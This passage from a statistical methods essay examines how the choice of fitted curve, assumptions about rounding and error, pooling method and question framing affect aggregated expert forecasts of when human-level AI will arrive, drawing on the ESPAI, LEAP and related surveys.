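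In the fixed-years half of the 2016 survey, respondents gave probabilities for 10 years ahead. That date passed in 2026, so analysts can now score the answers as given, without fitting a curve.

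## What if the stated numbers are only approximate?

Curves that pass exactly through a respondent's answers treat "20 years" as precise, but people usually round. In AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, 20 of the 21 median dates for seven milestones are multiples of five.

If A rounded to the nearest five years, "20" could mean anything from 17.5 to 22.5. A's J-QPD gives 44% at 17.5 and 55% at 22.5, so rounding alone could put the stated point off by about 6 percentage points. Rounding matters more for B. If B's "10" and "15" meant 8 and 17, B's average density between those dates would be 4.4 percentage points a year instead of 8. Rounding may therefore be part of why B is hard to fit.

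An analyst can allow for approximate answers by treating the respondent's curve as unknown and the stated points as evidence about it. This produces a band of plausible curves. The width of the band reflects the analyst's uncertainty about A's beliefs, rather than A's own uncertainty about HLMI.

### A prior over whole curves

Oakley and O'Hagan proposed such a method in 2007, partly to take account of the many distributions that would fit an expert's answers equally well. In their method, the analyst starts with a Gaussian process, a probability distribution over whole functions in which the values at any finite set of points are jointly normal. Daneshkhah, Hosseinian-Far and colleagues, in *Prior elicitation and evaluation of imprecise judgements for Bayesian analysis*, and Colman (2024), in *Prior distributions for Bayesian inference about extremes*, set out the steps:

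1. Choose a simple base density g, such as a normal with unknown mean m and variance v. For timelines, t could be the logarithm of the time until the event.
2. Write the expert's density as f(t) = g(t) · r(t). The ratio r varies smoothly around 1 with standard deviation σ. Its values at t and u have correlation exp(−(t − u)² / (2vb)), so a larger b makes r smoother.
3. Update on the stated probabilities and on the fact that the total probability is 1. Areas under a Gaussian process are also normally distributed, so for given values of m, v, b and σ this step has an exact formula.
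4. Sample m, v, b and σ from their updated distribution, draw a density for each sample, and discard any density that goes below zero. The remaining densities form the band.

The last step can waste a lot of computation, because a Gaussian process can produce negative densities. Gosling, O'Hagan and Oakley, in *Nonparametric elicitation for heavy-tailed prior distributions*, reduce the waste by adding the information that the density is positive at chosen points. Colman builds the curves from a finite set of knots, with constraints that make every draw a valid distribution.

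### What sets the width of the band

If the analyst treats the answers as exact, every curve passes through the stated points, so the band has no width there. Between the points, its width depends on σ and b. Doubling σ doubles the width, and a smoother ratio makes the band narrower.

A simplified calculation for A uses A's J-QPD as the base, fixes σ at 0.5 and b at 1, and skips the step that discards negative densities. With these settings, the density typically differs from the base by up to half, and the ratios at years 20 and 42 have a correlation of 0.61. The last column assumes that each stated probability has an independent error with a standard deviation of 2.5 percentage points.

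| Year | A's probability on the J-QPD | 95% band, exact answers | 95% band, approximate answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 50% | no width | ±4.6 points |
| 30 | 69% | ±2.1 points | ±5.3 points |
| 85 | 99% | ±0.6 points | ±0.7 points |

For A, a modest error in the answers creates more uncertainty at year 30 than the gap between the stated points does.

The narrow band at year 85 understates the uncertainty there. The method multiplies the ratio by the base density, so the band is narrow wherever the base density is close to zero. Even when A's answers are treated as approximate, the band allows a probability of at most 1.7% for dates after year 85. A lognormal tail gives 2.2% and a Cauchy tail 4.7%, and both match A's answers exactly.

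Gosling and colleagues addressed this problem by replacing the normal base with a t density, which can have much heavier tails. According to Colman, they treated all values from 0 to 40 as equally likely for its degrees of freedom, which control the weight of the tails. The analyst then has a range of possible tails but can learn little from three answers about which of them is right.

The base and smoothness settings can also exclude reasonable beliefs between the stated points. For B, the same settings give a band of roughly 69% to 73% at year 40, but B's first two-scenario mixture, which also matches all three answers, gives 61%. Someone who saw only the band would conclude that the second wave was almost impossible.

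The full method estimates σ from the mismatch between the base and the answers, so the estimate can fall to zero when they match perfectly. For example, a lognormal base perfectly fits answers of 10, 20 and 40 years, and the band can then disappear. Colman reports that Gosling and colleagues noticed this false certainty in the 2007 method. Daneshkhah and colleagues prevent the collapse with a prior that makes values of σ near zero very unlikely, but the width of the band then depends more on the prior. Fitting the base's two parameters to three answers leaves only one degree of freedom for estimating σ.

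### Imprecision and heavy tails

A small error in each answer can change the tail a lot, even if the analyst knows that the density is symmetric and has one peak. *On the elicitation of continuous, symmetric, unimodal distributions* shows this with an imaginary expert whose true belief is a standard normal distribution. She gives −0.67, 0 and 0.67 as her 25%, 50% and 75% points. A normal, a Cauchy and a t distribution with 5 degrees of freedom all match these three points exactly.

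She then adds −1.28 and 1.28 as her 10% and 90% points. Taken literally, the five judgments rule out the Cauchy. But the example allows each probability to be off by 2.5 points and each value by 0.05, and a Cauchy with a scale of 0.54 then fits all five. Its 99% point is about 17, compared with 2.3 for the normal. Only scales between about 0.53 and 0.55 work, but people are probably less precise about their tails than about the middle of their distribution, which would make a heavy tail easier to fit.

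Showing her the fitted curve may help, but it can't remove all the imprecision.

### Rounding errors and shared errors

More detailed answers reduce rounding error. Daneshkhah and colleagues illustrate this with the "roulette" method, in which an expert spreads chips over bins to show how likely each bin is. With 10 chips, every stated probability must be a multiple of 10%. In their example, which used four bins and an invented expert whose distribution was known, the 95% interval for the distribution's mean was 0.040 wide with 10 chips, 0.023 with 20 and 0.013 with 40.

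Another source of error, besides rounding, is that people can find it hard to put a number on a feeling such as "quite unlikely". They may choose the first number somewhat arbitrarily and then fit the later ones to it, so if A's probability by year 20 is too high, A's probability by year 22 is probably too high as well. Daneshkhah and colleagues represent such errors with a second Gaussian process, a smooth distortion that they add to the expert's true density.

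An analyst learns less from asking more questions when the same distortion affects all the answers, because only independent errors tend to cancel out as the number of answers grows. Even a respondent who draws a complete curve may have based it on a poor first number, so the analyst shouldn't treat every point on it as separate evidence.

### Asking people how unsure they are

Another approach is to ask the expert directly how imprecise the numbers are. Perepolkin, Goodrich and Sahlin (2023), in *Hybrid elicitation and quantile-parametrized likelihood*, keep the stated dates or values fixed and make the probabilities uncertain. For A, the dates 5, 20 and 50 divide the future into four periods, with stated probabilities of 10%, 40%, 40% and 10%. A Dirichlet distribution describes the uncertainty about these four probabilities, which must add up to 100%. Each draw gives four new probabilities,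 and therefore three new points, through which the analyst fits a metalog, and many draws give a band of curves. *Flexible Prior Elicitation via the Prior Predictive Distribution* (2020) similarly treated stated probabilities as uncertain, but fitted them with a chosen parametric model.

Perepolkin and colleagues illustrate the method with an imaginary interview about the weight of steelhead trout. A fisherman gives 4, 9 and 17 pounds as the 10%, 50% and 90% points. The interviewer then asks how many fish in a sample of 1,000 would weigh less than 4 pounds. The fisherman gives a median of 90 and quartiles of 70 and 120. Assuming that exactly 90 is correct, he then answers the same kind of question about fish between 4 and 9 pounds, and then about those over 17 pounds.

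The fitted Dirichlet has parameters of 3.77, 12.86, 10.72 and 2.70 for the four weight groups, from lightest to heaviest. Dividing the first by their total gives an average share of 12.5% for the lightest fish, which is above the fisherman's upper quartile of 12%. A plain Dirichlet has a single setting for precision, so it can't match his uncertainty about every group. A more flexible version, the Connor–Mosimann distribution, gives the lightest fish an average share of 9.6%.

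Perepolkin and colleagues then update the plain Dirichlet model with the real weights of 100 trout. Afterwards, the 90% interval for the share under 4 pounds runs from 3% to 9%. An HLMI forecast can't be updated this way because there is no sample of past HLMI arrivals, so its interval would stay as wide as the respondent's answers made it.

Lowering B's probability at year 15 from 50% to 46%, with the other answers unchanged, makes B's invalid metalog valid. If B is unsure by more than a few percentage points, the failure is weak evidence about B's beliefs. But if the analyst keeps only the valid draws, the band will be biased towards curves that a metalog can represent.

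The main drawback is the extra questions. The interview required nine additional numbers for one quantity. ESPAI's form is already long, so few respondents would have the patience for that many more questions.

### The quantile Gaussian process

Wadsworth and Niemi (2026), in *Quantile forecast matching with a bayesian quantile gaussian process model*, derive the errors from sampling theory instead of asking for them. Suppose someone draws n random values from a distribution and reports the sample's quantiles. For a large n, if F is the true CDF and tᵢ the reported quantile for probability pᵢ, then F(tᵢ) is approximately normal with mean pᵢ. The covariance between two of these values is

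[min(pᵢ, pⱼ) − pᵢ · pⱼ] / n

The error therefore has a standard deviation of √(p(1 − p) / n), which is largest at the median, and errors at neighbouring points tend to go in the same direction. The Dirichlet model has the same covariances if n is the sum of its parameters plus one. The fisherman's parameters add up to about 30, so his answers are about as precise as estimates from a sample of 31 fish, with a standard deviation of about 9 percentage points at the median.

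The analyst still needs a form for F. Wadsworth and Niemi use a mixture of normal curves with a Dirichlet-process prior on the weights. The first component gets a random share of the total weight, the second gets a random share of what is left, and so on. Later components usually get very little weight unless they are needed to fit the data. The fits could use up to 20 components but almost never used more than six.

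In simulations, Wadsworth and Niemi drew samples of 50 to 5,000 values from three distributions, one of them a two-part mixture, and tried to recover each distribution from 3 to 23 quantiles. The new model's 95% intervals contained the true quantiles nearly 100% of the time, so they were slightly too wide. A model with independent errors did much worse, especially with few quantiles. An older model, which uses the exact theory of ordered samples, performed about as well as the new one but was usually slower.

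The simulations are less encouraging for a survey with three answers, because every mixture model lost accuracy quickly as the number of quantiles fell below 11. The Dirichlet-process version deteriorated more slowly than an ordinary mixture with a fixed number of components. With 23 quantiles, an exact monotone spline was generally about as close to the true distribution as the error models, but it gave no band.

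Wadsworth and Niemi also fitted 151,041 forecasts of weekly flu hospitalisations from the 2023–24 US season, each with 23 quantiles. They removed quantiles equal to zero before fitting the new model. For every method, scores from the fitted curves correlated very highly with scores from the original quantiles. The error models stayed fairly close to the submitted quantiles, and the spline reproduced them perfectly by design. Because nobody knows the full distribution behind each forecast, the test can't show whether a departure from a submitted quantile corrected an error or introduced one.

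### Is a person like a random sample?

A flu model may well produce its quantiles from thousands of simulated outcomes, so n has a clear meaning. A researcher who types "20 years" hasn't sampled any outcomes, so n only expresses precision, and the formula needs some other justification.

For A, this approach gives sensible results. With n = 100, the errors are 3 percentage points at the 10% and 90% answers and 5 at the median. Dividing by the J-QPD's density converts these to about 1 year at year 5, 2 years at year 20 and 5 years at year 50. Larger errors at later dates make sense because people are probably less exact about distant dates, and they round them more coarsely.

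The same formula doesn't work for B. B's J-QPD rises by about 20 percentage points a year at year 10, so an error of 3 points corresponds to less than two months. This implies that B can date a 10% chance of HLMI to within a couple of months, when B may have rounded to the nearest five years. Random samples give precise quantiles where values are densely packed, but fitting a steep curve to a person's forecast doesn't make that person more precise.

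Wadsworth and Niemi can estimate an unknown n, but three answers contain almost no information about it. Their prior for n has a median of about 2,000, which implies an error of about 1 percentage point at the forecast's median. With ESPAI data, the estimate of n would depend mostly on this prior, and the curve would stay close to the stated points.

### How much should the curve be allowed to miss?

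The larger the error the analyst assumes, the less the fitted curve follows the answers and the closer it moves to the base curve. An error close to zero gives a nearly exact fit. If the base is a gamma, a large enough error would bring back the original problem, in which B's curve contradicts B's answers.

The argument for exact fitting is that any departure from the answers needs a reason. If A says 50% by year 20 and the published curve gives 46%, the 46% is the analyst's opinion unless there is evidence about A's errors. Exact fitting also makes the curve easy for others to check. But it can create features nobody believes in, such as B's sudden rise just before year 10, to hit a round number.

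An error model avoids this only if the assumed error size is about right, and the analyst can't estimate that size from a flexible curve that fits all three answers exactly. If the analyst instead fits a simple family of distributions to everyone's answers, the gaps between the curves and the answers reflect both people's errors and the family's failure to match their beliefs.

The best evidence would come from asking the same people the same question twice within a few weeks. Zhang and colleagues could match 49 respondents across two surveys, but the surveys were three years apart, so any difference in answers could be a real change of mind. *A Least-Squares Approach to Sample-Based Prior Elicitation* calculates how unreliable an expert can be before the reports stop being useful. When experts give example values and say how plausible each one is, the limit is a relative error of roughly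 60% for the distributions the paper considers. The paper compares this limit with eleven datasets of human frequency judgments. But those datasets can't be used to estimate the size of errors in HLMI answers, because judging how often something occurs is a different task from dating a single future event.

Until someone runs a repeat survey, rounding gives the most defensible minimum tolerance around the stated numbers. The analyst can read "20 years" as 17.5 to 22.5 and accept any smooth curve whose median falls in that range. This needs no assumption about n or σ, although the analyst still has to guess how coarsely each person rounded. It would change little for A, since the exact curves are already smooth, but it would let B's curve rise more gently around year 10 and keep its long tail.

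## Does the choice of curve change the pooled timeline?

The choice of curve usually changes the pooled timeline very little. When Adamczewski refitted the 2023 ESPAI answers with curves that match every respondent exactly, the pooled forecast hardly changed, although some individual forecasts changed a lot. The pooling method and the wording of the question matter far more, and each can shift some pooled dates by decades. The curve does matter for small panels, for dates well outside the stated ones, and for pooling based on odds.

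### Ways to combine forecasts

Suppose five experts put the probability of reaching a milestone by a certain year at 1%, 2%, 5%, 60% and 90%. The mean of these probabilities is 32%, the median is 5%, and the geometric mean of the odds gives 15%. An analyst calculates the last figure by converting each probability p into odds, p / (1 − p), multiplying the five odds together, taking the fifth root and converting the result back into a probability. Repeating any of these calculations for every year produces a pooled CDF.

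The mean barely changes when a small probability gets even smaller. In Adamczewski's example, one pair of experts gives 1% and 10%, and another gives 0.1% and 10%. From the first pair to the second, the mean falls only from 5.5% to 5.05%, while the geometric mean of odds falls from 3.2% to 1.0%. The geometric mean's greater sensitivity is an advantage only if the expert who said 0.1% had good reason to be so sure.

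Analysts can also pool dates at each probability instead of probabilities at each date. For A and B, averaging the two 90% dates gives year 125, while averaging their J-QPD curves gives a 90% date of about year 82. Averaging dates fails in a real survey, because a few answers of "never", coded as 100 million years, outweigh all the others.

With the median, pooling dates and pooling probabilities give the same curve. Adamczewski thought this was probably a theorem and asked readers for a proof or a counterexample. For an odd number of respondents, the proof is short. The median curve has reached probability p by date t exactly when more than half of the individual curves have. That happens exactly when more than half of the respondents' dates for p are no later than t, which means their median date is no later than t.

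With an even number of respondents, analysts usually take the midpoint of the two middle values as the median, and the two methods can then give different answers. With only A and B, for example, the median is the mean of their two values, so the methods again give 82 and 125 years. In a large survey, the two middle values are usually so close together that this makes no practical difference.

So if everyone in a group stated a 50% date, the group's median curve reaches 50% at the median of those dates, whichever exact-fitting curves the analyst used. Respondent A's answers are the HLMI medians from the fixed-probabilities half of the 2023 survey, so the median curve for that half passes through A's three points.

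### A pool of gammas is not a gamma

The mean of n CDFs is a mixture in which each respondent's curve has a weight of 1/n. If a thousand respondents each have a two-parameter gamma distribution, the pooled curve has 2,000 parameters and can take shapes that no single gamma can.

In the published 2023 results, for example, the pooled HLMI curve reached 20%, 50% and 80% after about 8, 24 and 87 years. The time to 80% is 3.6 times the time to 50%, which is 3.0 times the time to 20%. In any gamma distribution the first ratio is smaller than the second, so the pooled curve can't be a gamma, although every curve that went into it was. For FAOL the ratios are 9.4 and 3.1, even further from a gamma. The long upper tail comes mostly from sceptical respondents, whose whole curves lie far to the right.

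This flexibility doesn't correct errors in the individual fits. If B's gamma is wrong about year 40, that error enters the pool with a weight of 1/n.

### What moved the 2023 dates

Using log loss or any of the other curves Adamczewski tried (his exact-fitting ones, the Weibull and the generalised gamma) had at most a small effect on the pooled CDF. He shows the comparisons as plots without giving dates, so a shift of a year or two could be hard to see, though a shift of decades would be visible.

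His headline forecast nevertheless looks very different from the earlier ones, because he also pooled by the median instead of the mean and combined the HLMI and FAOL answers into one forecast. He resampled the FAOL group so that both questions had equal weight. The third row of the table below is an estimate of the effect of combining the two questions without his other changes. It averages the two published curves, with straight lines between the reported dates.

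| Forecast from the 2023 survey | 20% date | 50% date | 80% date |
|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI, gammas, mean | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
| FAOL, gammas, mean | 2051 | 2110 | 2843 |
| Both questions, gammas, mean (estimate) | about 2037 | about 2080 | after 2110 |
| Both questions, exact curves, median (Adamczewski) | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |

Adamczewski's table gives 2110 as the 50% date for FAOL, slightly earlier than the 2116 that Grace and colleagues published.

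Combining the questions explains most of the move from 2047 to 2073, but it can't explain the 80% date. In 2110 the HLMI curve is at 80% and the FAOL curve is at 50%, which average to 65%, yet Adamczewski's curve reached 80% in 2103. Since the new curves had little effect, using the median must account for nearly all of that difference. It also seems to have made the 20% date about a decade later.

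This fits the pattern for every milestone he plotted, in which the median curve starts below the mean curve and later overtakes it, so the median always suggests more certainty. This happens for FAOL because opinion is polarised. For 2080 and 2100, one large cluster of respondents gave probabilities near zero and another gave probabilities near 100%. The mean lies between the clusters, where there are few respondents. The median lies in the larger cluster and moves quickly to the other when a few respondents switch.

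Adamczewski rates his confidence that the median is an improvement as "very low", and chose it mainly because it gives the same result whether one pools dates or probabilities. He has high confidence in the exact curves, which made almost no difference. For a question as polarised as FAOL, the mean seems the safer summary, since a steep median curve could easily be mistaken for agreement. Showing the spread of opinion helps with either method. In his combined forecast, the middle half of respondents gave probabilities from 1% to 60% by 2048, and from 25% to 100% by 2103.

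Whether to combine HLMI and FAOL at all is a separate dispute. Adamczewski argues that they are two framings of one question, and that readers will pick a single number anyway. Of seven articles he found that cited either result from the 2023 survey, six gave only HLMI and one gave both. He also points out that earlier analysts already merged the fixed-years and fixed-probabilities answers, so they have little reason to object in principle to merging framings. But the combined date of 2073 is far from the pooled answer to either question. Publishing it next to the two separate dates would show the disagreement.

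### Why the curve has so little effect

Adamczewski suggests that the effect is small because most of the gamma fits were acceptable. He checked the fits informally with histograms of the residuals. Several histograms looked clearly biased, but in most cases about 80% of the residuals were quite close to zero. He says he still doesn't fully understand why the effect is so small and hasn't made it a priority to find out.

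Some of the explanation is arithmetic. In the fixed-years half of the sample, the mean stated chance of HLMI was 18.3% within 10 years, 34.7% within 20 and 54.6% within 40. Curves that match every answer exactly must have these means at those dates, so their averages can differ only between and beyond them. The average of gamma fits can differ from these means only by the average residual.

Taking the mean also limits how much a bad fit can change the pooled forecast. A gamma that overshoots a stated 90% can be wrong by a huge factor in odds, but by at most 10 percentage points in probability. If 15% of respondents had curves that were 10 points too high at the same date, the pooled probability would rise by 1.5 points. Errors between the stated dates can be larger. At year 40, B's J-QPD gives 71%, while the least-squares gamma gives almost 100%. Even if 15% of the sample answered like B,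 and everyone else's gamma fit perfectly, the pooled mean at year 40 would be only about 4 points too high.

Disagreement among experts masks much of the remaining effect of the choice of curve. A badly fitted gamma often makes one person's forecast too narrow, but the width of the pooled curve depends heavily on how much people disagree. The middle 70% of answers for the 50% date of HLMI ran from 7 to 50 years, a range nearly as wide as A's from the 10% date to the 90% date.

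A bad fit often has no effect on the pooled median. If the median for some year is 60% and B's probability changes from 74% to 100%, the median stays at 60% because B is above it both times.

Adamczewski did not test these mechanisms separately. His code is open, so anyone could do this, for example by replacing only the worst 15% of the gammas and measuring how much the pooled timeline changes.

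### The 2019 survey

Zhang and colleagues had already compared pooling methods on 289 forecasts of human-level machine intelligence, which they defined as machines doing over 90% of economically relevant tasks better than the median paid worker. Their main method built one new gamma distribution from the median shape parameter and the median scale parameter of the fitted gammas. They compared this method with the mean of the probabilities and with LOESS, a smoothing method that fits local regressions to the data and assumes no particular distribution.

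Every method gave a 50% date of about 2060, with small variations. The median-parameters curve was steeper than the other two, so it gave later dates for low probabilities and earlier dates for high ones.

Part of the reason may be that the pooled curve must itself be a gamma, so this method loses the flexibility of a mixture. Taking the median shape and the median scale separately can also combine one person's shape with another's scale. Suppose three respondents have shapes of 1.5, 11.6 and 2, and scales of 17, 1.3 and 40 years. Their median forecasts are about 20, 15 and 67 years away. The pooled gamma takes its shape of 2 from the third person and its scale of 17 years from the first, so its median is about 29 years away.

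Zhang and colleagues preferred the method because it is simple, resists outliers and was more accurate in earlier research. They also applied it to the 2016 ESPAI answers and got a 50% date of 2058, compared with 2061 when the original analysts averaged the probabilities. Both analyses started from gamma curves, so in this case changing the pooling method moved the 50% date by only three years.

### The effect of the question's framing

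The framing of the question moves the middle of the timeline much further than the choice of curve does. For HLMI in 2023, the median respondent asked for probabilities at fixed years gave a 30% chance within 20 years, while the median respondent asked for dates at fixed probabilities gave a 50% chance within 20 years. Adamczewski found a similar gap for retail salespeople. A 50% chance by 2043 was the median answer in the fixed-years framing, but it was as late as the 85th percentile of answers in the fixed-probabilities framing.

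Zhang and colleagues report that the fixed-probabilities framing made timelines in their survey 57% shorter. They seem to have read a regression coefficient of −0.57 as a percentage. The regression predicts the logarithm of the number of years, so the coefficient means timelines were about 43% shorter, which is still a large effect.

In *Subjective Experience in AI Systems*, the framing changed the slope instead of the median. These are the AI researchers' probabilities from the fitted curves, which came from several flexible families tried in sequence:

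| By year | Fixed-years framing, mean | Fixed-probabilities framing, mean | Both framings, mean | Both framings, median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 18% | 4% | 11% | 1% |
| 2030 | 30% | 15% | 23% | 10% |
| 2050 | 49% | 52% | 50% | 50% |
| 2100 | 66% | 77% | 71% | 90% |
| 2200 | 76% | 90% | 83% | 98% |

The curves for the two framings differ by a factor of nearly five in 2025 and cross shortly before 2050. A test comparing the respondents' median dates found no difference between the framings (p = .882), but this test can't detect a difference between curves that cross near the middle.

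The higher figure for 2025 is based on respondents' answers. The fixed-years form asked about 2024, and the mean answer was 12.5%. The lowest probability on the other form was 10%, and the median date given for it was 2030, so for most of that group the 2025 value comes from the lower tail produced by the fitting program.

The last two columns use the same fitted curves and differ only in how the analyst pools them. They match for 2050 but are 19 points apart for 2100.

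### Dates from the newest surveys

ESPAI's latest round, with data from December 2024, again has a large gap between the two wordings. According to Portfolio, 1,580 researchers remained in the analysis, and the 50% dates were 2042 for HLMI and 2098 for FAOL. That 56-year gap is about three times the total change in the HLMI date since 2016. AI Impacts planned to switch to Adamczewski's code, which can pool by the mean or the median, so the dates from the last two rounds may come from different methods, which is worth checking before comparing them.

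The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which the Forecasting Research Institute launched in June 2025, surveys fewer people but asks each to give more thought to their answers. Experts spent a median of 44 minutes on each of the first three surveys, according to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025). In the April and May 2026 round, the institute summarised the group by the median answer to each question. Superforecasters, people with a strong record in forecasting tournaments, gave 2047 as the 50% date for artificial general intelligence (AGI), assuming that it arrives before 2100, three years earlier than the experts' date of 2050.

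Summaries of this kind don't require fitting a curve to each expert's answers, since the median of the stated dates is already a point on the median curve. Klement's *How fast is AI going to develop?* reproduces a chart from a 2026 study by Ezra Karger and others that summarizes growth forecasts the same way. The line is the median of the participants' 50% forecasts, and the shaded band runs from the median 10% forecast to the median 90% forecast.

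A curve is needed only to estimate a point that the experts didn't state. For example, LEAP's experts give a 20% chance that the panel won't agree on AGI before 2100, so their overall 50% date is the one with a conditional probability of roughly 62.5% (0.8 · 62.5% = 50%). That date should lie between their stated 50% and 75% dates of 2050 and 2065. A straight line puts it at about 2057, and no reasonable curve could move it by more than a few years.

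| Group | Milestone | 50% date |
|---|---|---|
| ESPAI, December 2024 | HLMI | 2042 |
| ESPAI, December 2024 | FAOL | 2098 |
| LEAP experts, spring 2026 | AGI, if it arrives before 2100 | 2050 |
| LEAP superforecasters, spring 2026 | AGI, if it arrives before 2100 | 2047 |

These dates are not strictly comparable because the definitions differ. LEAP's definition, for instance, covers only non-physical work, so it should be easier to meet than HLMI's.

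The timeline also depends on who is surveyed. In Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, half of the respondents expected HLMI by 2030 and 90% by 2040. These are shares of respondents, not pooled probabilities, but the group's median is still about 12 years earlier than ESPAI's. Epoch AI characterises the respondents roughly as junior AI professionals with views common in the AI safety community.

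### Where one person's curve still matters

A single expert's forecast depends entirely on the curve fitted to it, and a small panel's forecast depends on the fitted curves almost as much. For a panel of A and B, the mean probability of HLMI by year 40 is 76% with J-QPDs and 90% with least-squares gammas. Adding eight experts whose curves fit well would cut this 14-point gap to about 3 points.

Pooling doesn't cancel errors that are in the same direction for everyone. This is a problem for very early dates, where the choice of curve can change even A's probability by a factor of three. An analyst who uses one family of curves for the whole survey will distort nearly all the lower tails in the same way, so the pooled probability from a thousand respondents like A would be just as uncertain as A's own.

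Late dates have the same weakness, and for FAOL it affects the headline number, the pooled 50% date. That date is 87 years after the survey, but the fixed-years form stops at 50 years, where the mean stated probability is only 25%. For the half of the sample that answered this form, the analyst has extrapolated everything after year 50.

For the respondent with the median FAOL answers in the fixed-years half, a gamma curve gives a probability of about 29% by year 100. Tails fitted through the last two points give 24% if lognormal, 50% if normal and 98% if Cauchy. If everyone in that half had answered like this, switching from lognormal to normal tails would raise the pooled mean at year 100 by 13 points. Adamczewski's comparison therefore suggests that his curves and the gamma extrapolate similarly on average, but it doesn't show that every exact-fitting curve would give the same FAOL date.

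Bad fits do the most harm when forecasts are pooled by the geometric mean of their odds. B gave 90% by year 200, which is odds of 9 to 1, but the least-squares gamma gives odds above 10⁴⁵ to 1. In a group of 100 people, that one error multiplies the geometric mean by at least 2.7, which would turn a pooled 80% into about 92%. The same error would raise the mean of the probabilities by only 0.1 percentage points.

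Adamczewski couldn't apply the method directly to ESPAI because in almost every year, many fitted curves are indistinguishable from 0% or 100%. A single such value can force the whole pool to that extreme. Better curves would remove only some of these cases, since many respondents entered 0% or 100% themselves.

He therefore tried winsorising, which replaces every probability beyond some limit with the limit itself. With limits of roughly 10% and 90%, the geometric mean of odds gave about the same pooled curve as the ordinary mean. He considers those limits quite extreme, since half of the respondents had answered questions about 10% and 90% probabilities. But they would completely cancel the effect of B's bad gamma at year 200, by cutting its value to the 90% that B stated. With limits of 0.1% and 99.9%, the same gamma would raise the pooled odds in a group of 100 by about 5%, and 15 respondents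 like B would double them.
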